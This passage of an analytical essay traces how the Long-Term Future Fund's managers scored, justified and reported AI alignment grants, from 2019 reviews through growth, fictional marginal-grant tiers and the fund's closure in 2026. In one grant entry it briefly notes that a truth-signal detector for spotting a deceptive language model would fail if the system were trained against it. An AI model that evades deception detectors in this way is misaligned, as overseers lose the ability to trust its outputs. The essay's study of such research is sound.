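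This is a stronger public case than Zhu had made for the deconfusion grants, since anyone can read the posts and the argument for the project. The endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem, because Hubinger also worked at MIRI, and colleagues at a small institute are likely to share assumptions about which theories matter. Four of the six managers gave the grant the maximum score, a fifth gave a lower one and the sixth did not score it. The average would have been 3.0 even if the fifth had given a −5, so the grant did not depend on one enthusiastic manager.

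The fund's repeated grants to Joe Collman show how managers made decisions when they had less written work to judge. Collman worked on AI safety via debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot false claims. He received $10,000 in 2019 and $25,000 in 2020. In July 2021, as Bergal and colleagues reported, Gleave recommended another $35,000. Collman had found a new problem with debate, which Gleave considered a real contribution, and had a promising idea for a better version. But Gleave could not fully assess the idea because Collman had not written it up in detail.

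Gleave wrote that he would usually want a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because risky research may produce nothing for a while, but said he would give more weight to concrete output next time. This public condition is close to the kind of forecast that the committee had found too much work, yet it took only one sentence to write. It is vague about how much output would be enough.

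Renewals also gave managers a chance to revise their opinions publicly. Habryka had backed Alex Turner in 2019 while doubting that impact measures would lead anywhere. By September 2020 he was still sceptical but "substantially more open" to the approach, because of Turner's work since then and because other researchers told him it had influenced their thinking. This is one of the few cases where readers can follow a manager's opinion of a research direction across grants.

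### Sempere's review

Nobody had gone through a whole set of the fund's grants to see what became of them until Nuño Sempere did so in 2021. He took the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, which had given recipients at least two years to produce something. For each grantee he searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and then judged how the project had gone. He deliberately kept this quick, aiming for 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* he sorted the remaining 23:

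| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven grants did as well as expected or better, six did worse, and six left too little information to judge. Sempere summed this up as "a 30 to 40% success rate". He found that intuitively disappointing but thought it might be about right for hits-based giving.

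He did not show how he arrived at that figure, and it doesn't match a simple count, which gives 48% (11 of 23). Those eleven grants received about 41% of the money, which is close to the top of his range. The table is more useful than any single rate drawn from it, because the rate depends on which grants are counted. It falls to 26% if only the six grants that beat expectations count as successes, and rises to 65% (11 of 17) if the six unknown cases are left out.

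"As expected" is also a difficult standard to apply to a fund that expects many grants to fail, since a long shot that failed could count as going as expected. Without forecasts from the managers, Sempere had to decide for himself what would have been reasonable to expect.

One of Sempere's two published examples was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos explaining AI alignment. Miles's earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but added that its value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly. View counts don't measure those effects, and even so, this grant was unusually easy to measure. For a theoretical project, a search may find a paper without showing whether its ideas are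 right or whether anyone needed them.

A search can't find unpublished work either, which matters a lot here because the six grants with very little information received more money than any other group. It also doesn't show what the grantees would have done without the money, or what happened to the applicants the fund rejected. In the 2020 session, one manager knew of no rejected project that had turned out to be really good, but had not checked systematically and would only have heard about projects that somebody else had funded.

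Sempere found that people who already had experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. This supports the managers' reliance on past work, although the sample is small and experienced people may also be better at leaving evidence of their work online. He shared his individual assessments with some of the managers but did not publish them, because he worried about distressing grantees and about harming someone with a mistaken judgment. Outsiders therefore can't match his ratings to the reasons Habryka and the other managers gave.

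### More grants, fewer reasons

The long write-ups were already disappearing. The *December 2021* report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues covered 34 grants, and Bergal explained that the entries were shorter because the fund was making more grants and managers had limited time. The entry for one $90,000 grant is a single sentence saying that it pays for six months of independent alignment research, and the only reason given is the recipient's strong record. Hubinger recommended another $50,000 for Wentworth in just two sentences, because he could refer to the earlier report. The recipient of the $90,000 grant was anonymous, so readers had no earlier report to consult.

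The fund then grew much faster. In *Reflections on My Time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, published in August 2023 as she was stepping down, Bergal gave the figures:

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Money granted | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |

Applications had roughly quadrupled, and grants had increased nearly eightfold. Even at one hour each, write-ups for 263 grants would take a manager working five hours a week about a year.

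Bergal had caused part of the growth herself by replacing the three yearly rounds with rolling applications, which she believed brought in good projects that other funders could not consider. But managers now had deadlines all year round, and still more people applied because of the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors in the field. By 2023, most applications went to only one manager by default, and Bergal checked the result. She described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". This changed what the average score meant, because an enthusiast's score was now averaged with few others.

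Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports and moved the fund to a public database of grants. She saw this as a choice between adding to public knowledge about grantmaking and making more good grants, and she had always believed more in the second. She thought the tradeoff had been worthwhile, but accepted that others could reasonably disagree. She had hoped that managers would still publish their reasons voluntarily, but conceded that they obviously would not without her active encouragement.

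She had also made public reporting optional for grantees in 2021, which she thought brought in better applications. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the funding that the managers recommended went to grants that the fund did not report publicly. That is a modest share, and some applicants have good reasons for privacy. Anyone trying to learn how the managers judged research lost more from the thinner reports on the other 89%, which usually showed who received the money and what it was for, but no longer explained why the managers had recommended the grant.

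Bergal's case depends on whether the hours saved really produced more good grants, and she offered her impression of the results. Seven recipients stood out to her as examples of "great" grants:

- Manifold Markets, a website for betting on future events
- AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research
- Robert Miles
- the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting study
- David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety group at Cambridge
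- Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment
- SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors

Hits-based giving is supposed to produce a few large successes, so the list is relevant evidence. But Bergal chose the examples herself and didn't say how she had judged them. Only Kosoy is on the list mainly for theoretical research, while most of the others made something the public could watch, use or join. The fund's theory grants may have done less well, or their successes may just be harder to recognise.

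### The return of the network problem

Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, largely agreed with Bergal's account and added in the comments that the managers had very little time, training or support, but a fair amount of power. In her view, they therefore relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions of applicants, which made known applicants much more likely to get money. The fund could easily support people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities, but was much less likely to notice promising people outside them. It also tended to avoid ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess, or to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them.

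Commenters had said similar things in 2019, when Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with several of his grantees. Kagan gave no figures, but had seen the decisions being made and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Kagan's explanation also fits Habryka's earlier estimate that assessing a stranger takes 5 to 10 extra hours. Those hours are the easiest to cut when applications quadruple and managers' hours do not. After FTX collapsed, Kagan left because of other duties, and did not return, partly out of scepticism about moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision.

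Kagan proposed hiring a full-time chair, and managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal had tried hiring people she considered weaker, and found that it took up her time. They sometimes wanted to reject applications that she thought were very good, or missed a serious problem with a bad one. She could not tell from their summaries when this had happened, so she felt she had to read the applications herself. She was fairly confident that a lower hiring standard would lead to worse grants by her own judgment, but unsure whether faster decisions would make up for it. Caleb Parikh, the only full-time employee of EA Funds, had also become less keen on hiring managers who only just met the standard. He now preferred to create junior posts and add people who could supervise them.

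## August 2023 to 2026: describing the grants near the funding bar

The managers continued to give written reasons for some grants. In the summer of 2023 they published another long payout report, *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), which covers 16 months and 327 grants worth $12.2 million. Only 15 grants have longer entries, and most of the rest have one line each. In three of the longer entries, a manager backed alignment research despite doubting its direction or being unable to assess it.

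Habryka recommended $220,000 for another year of Alex Turner's research, about seven times the 2019 grant. Turner was now working on shard theory, the idea that training gives a system many separate drives that depend on context. Habryka still disagreed strongly with the direction. But he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner kept getting more insight than Habryka expected from an approach Habryka thought would fail. He argued that funders should consider it especially important to reward work that shows they were partly wrong.

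This is a better reason than his deference in 2019 because it refers to results. He liked Turner's recent attempts to steer language models by changing their internal activity. He also valued some theorems about when AI systems seek power, although he regretted their formal style, which had led people to read too much into them. He said he had no room to explain how any of this had changed his mind, so readers get his conclusions but little of his reasoning.

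Habryka also recommended $100,000 to cover half of Vanessa Kosoy's pay for two years, with MIRI paying the other half. He had engaged little with Kosoy's main work, which is very technical, and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on positive references and on Kosoy's comments in other online discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of alignment. He expected the work to expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, but warned that he was relying too much on other people's judgment to trust this prediction. Bergal put Kosoy on her list of great grants that same summer, making this one of the fund's few celebrated theory grants even though Habryka had not been able to assess the work directly.

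The third entry is easier to dispute. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, asked whether the project would help if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues were to receive $167,480 to extend a method for finding a signal inside a language model that represents whether a statement is true. The signal should behave like a probability, so its values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The team wanted to add constraints by considering two statements at once.

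Larsen thought this might help a company notice that its system was deceptive. But the detector could not fix the underlying problem, because it would fail if the company trained the system against it. None of the applicants had an established research record, but they had begun to replicate the original paper and had strong references from its lead author, Colin Burns, and from John Wentworth. Burns knew the method better than almost anyone, though he had an interest in seeing people build on it.

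Many grant decisions now depended on how much money was available. Bergal and colleagues reported that the funding bar had risen at the end of 2022, and that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The managers had also put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above the bar on hold because they did not know how much the fund would raise.

### Fictional grants for each level of funding

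Donors deciding whether to give needed to know what an extra dollar would buy, and a fund's past successes are a poor guide to that. In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh tried to answer the question for the Long-Term Future Fund in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

Parikh ranked all applications from the previous six months by average score and, starting from the top, added up their costs. He then grouped the applications into tiers by the total budget the fund would need to pay for them and everything ranked above them. He and Zhang picked some from each tier at random, and Zhang altered and blended these into fictional grants. The table gives one alignment grant from each tier. Each tier contains only grants that the fund would probably not make with the budget of the tier above it.

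| Raised over six months | Funding bar | Example of an added grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to look for new ways that advanced models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting AI systems |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher |
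| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to move into agent foundations, after an earlier grant without substantial results |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution |

With $1.2 million, the fund would probably make all the grants in the $100,000 and $1 million tiers and spend the remaining $200,000 on a few from the $5 million tier. At the time, it had about $1 million in reserves and promised donations and was aiming for $5 million.

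The bar was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. In August it was 2.9, between the levels for $1 million and $5 million. It peaked around September and then fell as donations came in. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was back to roughly its early 2023 level by the spring of 2024. An application with a score of 2.6 would have passed in June 2023 but failed in August.

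### A strong graduate and a disappointing first grant

The $55,000 and $85,000 grants both pay for a year of research by someone with a doctorate in computer science. The $55,000 grant is in the top tier, and its applicant is highly recommended and lives somewhere cheap. The $85,000 grant is three tiers lower. Its applicant has already had a grant to learn about machine learning safety and has little to show for it.

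These descriptions suggest that the managers paid close attention to recommendations, past results and cost, but they include almost nothing about how the managers judged the research direction. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what it means for something to have beliefs and goals, and a reader can't tell whether the managers thought it less promising than studying how current models fail. The earlier grant is also weak evidence about this project, because someone who struggled to learn practical machine learning might still be good at theory. And since Zhang blended real applications, there may have been no applicant with this combination of history and plans.

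Zhang then described a common type of application near the bar. A student or recent graduate from a top university wants 6 to 12 months of funding for a project. The applicant's mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. The applicant is clearly interested and somewhat more able than average, but not exceptional. Zhang thought a typical one would fall a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0, so the fund would have accepted it before November 2022 and rejected it afterwards.

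Unlike Turner, the student has no long public record, so a manager has little to judge except the mentor's opinion. The mentor may know the research area far better than the managers do, but also gains an assistant whom somebody else pays. Zhang said stronger signs of talent, dedication or relevant experience would raise his opinion of such an application, and signs of dishonesty or reckless behaviour would lower it.

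### How far to trust the tiers

Zhang and Parikh explained that managers were mainly estimating whether a grant would pass the bar, so they scored applications less carefully when the result was clear either way. The order of the top two tiers and the content of the $10 million tier are therefore less reliable than they look. The method works best for grants close to the bar, which are also the ones a donor's next dollar would fund.

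Fund managers used the voting scale differently. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's post, one manager said they usually gave a low positive score to a grant they weakly suspected of being slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another would give such a grant a negative score and offer to change or delete the vote if others felt strongly. Two managers with the same opinion of a grant could therefore move its average score in different directions.

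The sampling was also crude because every grant had an equal chance of selection. One commenter pointed out that grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th, so picking a few this way could give too much prominence to small ones. A sample meant to show where a dollar goes should give larger grants a higher chance of selection. A manager agreed with the commenter.

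Two other limitations matter more for judging research. Zhang and Parikh left out most of what they knew about the applicants, although they said that applicant quality and fit strongly affected their decisions. The grantees are also fictional, so nobody can look them up two years later to learn whether the $55,000 grant, for example, was a good idea. Sempere's review was possible because the fund had named people and projects.

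Readers liked the post anyway. One had been going through the fund's grants database by hand to learn what it supported, and was glad to find out where the bar was. Another had heard that EA Funds would stop publishing all its grants, and thought the post went "a long way towards remedying that". A third had considered donating elsewhere because they didn't know enough about how the fund worked, but now expected to keep donating to it.

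A donor can learn more about the next grant from a few well-chosen examples than from hundreds of one-line entries. But these readers described how well they understood the fund, and a donor can understand a fund's choices without evidence that they are good. Zhang and Parikh were also trying to raise money, though they told donors to give elsewhere if they had a better use for the money.

### The questions of September 2023

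The managers answered more questions the next month, in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. One manager put the fund's capacity at about 1.5 full-time staff for roughly 250 grants a year. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, that is 2,700 hours, or about three hours for each of the 878 applications from the year to March 2023. This is less than Habryka had thought necessary for a stranger, even assuming the staff spent no time on fundraising or administration.

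When asked which grants caused the most disagreement, a manager said that the fund had been too overwhelmed to discuss grants much, and that one manager and the chair still handled the vast majority of them. According to another answer in the same session, two or three people rated each application, with more rating those near the bar. Both answers can be true if the extra scores took little work, but then an average of three scores might reflect only one real investigation.

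When managers did disagree about research, it was over some of the same things as in 2019. Some would fund a project that nobody on the team found convincing if the applicant had done useful work before or had good endorsements. Others gave this evidence less weight. Sometimes one manager thought a project could be enormously valuable and another thought it was useless.

In one answer, a manager comparing the LTFF with other funders wrote that the field ought to have careful evaluations of past grants and detailed estimates of their value, and that "we aren't very competent". The manager considered the fund reasonably transparent by the field's standards, but said that it rarely gave feedback to rejected applicants and gave little to successful ones.

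### Projects that others have already rejected

Most of what the managers knew about rejected applicants stayed private. Zhang (2023) explained why in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. If a well-known project is still unfunded, other funders may have looked at it and found a problem that an outsider can't see. A new donor who funds whatever looks good will then fund a disproportionate share of the bad projects, which Zhang called adverse selection.

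More funders can make the problem worse. Suppose five funders independently examine a project with a hidden flaw, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it and pays is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Zhang had seen a version of this, in which several donors said they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them too, but more slowly. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected those projects.

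He gave other examples, with details changed. An academic proposed a line of research as new, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant, not even negative ones, and had not explained why. In some cases Zhang found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

Zhang thought it was often unwise or unethical to publish such reasons. They may include confidential information, and writing them up takes time. Negative comments could also discourage good applicants, and other funders might copy what was only one person's opinion. Zhang described a case where this last worry would have applied. He was looking into minor concerns about an applicant when he learned that another funder had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was fairly sure that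 none of his concerns had come true.

How much screening is worthwhile depends on how bad the worst projects are. A commenter from Manifold Markets, which had looked "pretty sketchy" to some early funders, compared two sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing, so funding all of them gains 600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything loses 1,000. The commenter thought reality was closer to the first set, where missing the one great project loses more value than funding all the bad ones. Nobody in the discussion had data to show which set was more realistic.

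Zhang and others were setting up ways for funders to share their assessments privately. One commenter objected that private channels spread mistaken judgments just as public ones do, without giving the applicant a chance to respond. The commenter thought a funder should publicly report serious misconduct, such as faked data, but let other funders form their own opinions about research quality. The commenter also wanted funders to say publicly when a sufficiently large grant had achieved nothing.

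That last proposal would have helped outsiders most. Zhang wrote that mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for rejection on his list, so the managers were evidently acting on some results. But outsiders could see only that a grantee received no further money, which might equally mean that the person had found a job.

### The last detailed reasons

In November 2023 the fund published a narrower list of fictional grants, based on promising applications it had just turned down for lack of money. One was $130,000 for a year of independent alignment research, partly on formal ideas about corrigibility, by someone with several well-received posts. Another was $50,000 for building lie detectors for language models. That applicant's earlier, smaller grant had been fairly successful, but not in the top 5% of the previous year's results. The managers described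 the applicants more fully than in August, but still didn't explain why they thought the research would or wouldn't help. When the funding bar fell a few months later, Zhang and colleagues advised donors to treat the listed grants as ones the fund would now narrowly accept.

The fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024 covers 141 grants worth $5.4 million. The fund accepted 19% of applications, down from 37% in the previous period. Zhang wrote longer entries for six grants and warned that they were probably not typical. Several entries describe what happened afterwards, which earlier reports seldom did for new grants.

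The smallest of the six grants, $1,500 to Joshua Clymer for computing time, produced the clearest result. He used it to test whether a model that learns to follow instructions on easy tasks also follows them on hard ones. He and his co-authors found that it does not do so naturally, even when it probably has the information needed to answer correctly, and they published a benchmark for testing this.

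Logan Smith's work was a larger success but harder to judge. The fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The AI company Anthropic published similar work that caused great excitement. Zhang, who is not an expert in the area, thought the research by Anthropic and the independent researchers was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023.

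A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, and thought Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only Anthropic had provided enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to decide. He printed the objection next to his own opinion. Even with a published paper and a close comparison, the fund could not establish how much its grants had contributed.

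Zhang also described a split among the managers over a $99,330 grant for websites and other infrastructure for the AI safety field. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it in detail doubted that it met the bar. The grant passed a vote. Zhang explained that the fund's general policy was to lean towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral.

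This appears to be the last payout report with reasons for named grants. In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictional cases, mixing applications it had narrowly accepted with ones it had narrowly rejected. The nine cases range from $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of a language model with readable programs to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research on making AI systems predictable. They include more about each applicant's record than the August 2023 cases did, but the fund didn't reveal which ones it had accepted, and a reader complained about this. Mixing the cases gives donors a fair picture of what more money would buy, but it hides where the managers set the funding bar.

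In another post in late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund reported that it was making fewer grants to beginners changing careers, because training programmes now served many of them. It expected to support more mid-career people and more researchers who already had some training. It also admitted that it often fell short of its goal of being open about grants and decisions.

### Merger and closure

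The announcements of 2025 and 2026 cover staff and organisation, with no new scores, funding bar or reasons for individual grants. In April 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* described EA Funds as having two full-time employees, with part-time contractors making most of the grant decisions. The merger stopped the processing of new grant recommendations for two months that summer.

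A year later, the new director of EA Funds concluded that each fund needed full-time leadership. Applicants had sometimes waited too long for decisions, and the funds had done too little fundraising and communication. The director was hiring new leaders for the LTFF and expected to rename it.

The old managers left instead, and the fund closed in August 2026. Parikh, who had led it, explained for EA Funds that many other funders now supported AI safety and that the managers had other work they thought would do more good. Some of the grants he found most exciting also created legal or reputational risks for CEA, and he had gradually narrowed what he was willing to consider.

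Parikh disagreed with the director about full-time grantmaking. He thought full-time staff were useful for processing many small grants but had too little contact with technical work to develop deep views of their own. By then there was some evidence for both views. More staff time would probably have helped with the slow decisions and thin reporting, but the most useful judgments about research had usually come from managers who worked in or close to the field.

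Parikh closed the fund rather than hand over its name because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reached a similar conclusion. It had relied on the LTFF after evaluating it in 2023. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new team and a somewhat different remit, and in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* Giving What We Can declined to extend its evaluation to the new fund.

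The old managers were to direct about $2.8 million of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter approved of the waiver but said the greater risk was favouritism in choosing recipients, since many would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

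The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Its full-time team plans to publish quarterly reports with figures on its grants and explanations of a representative selection. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026.
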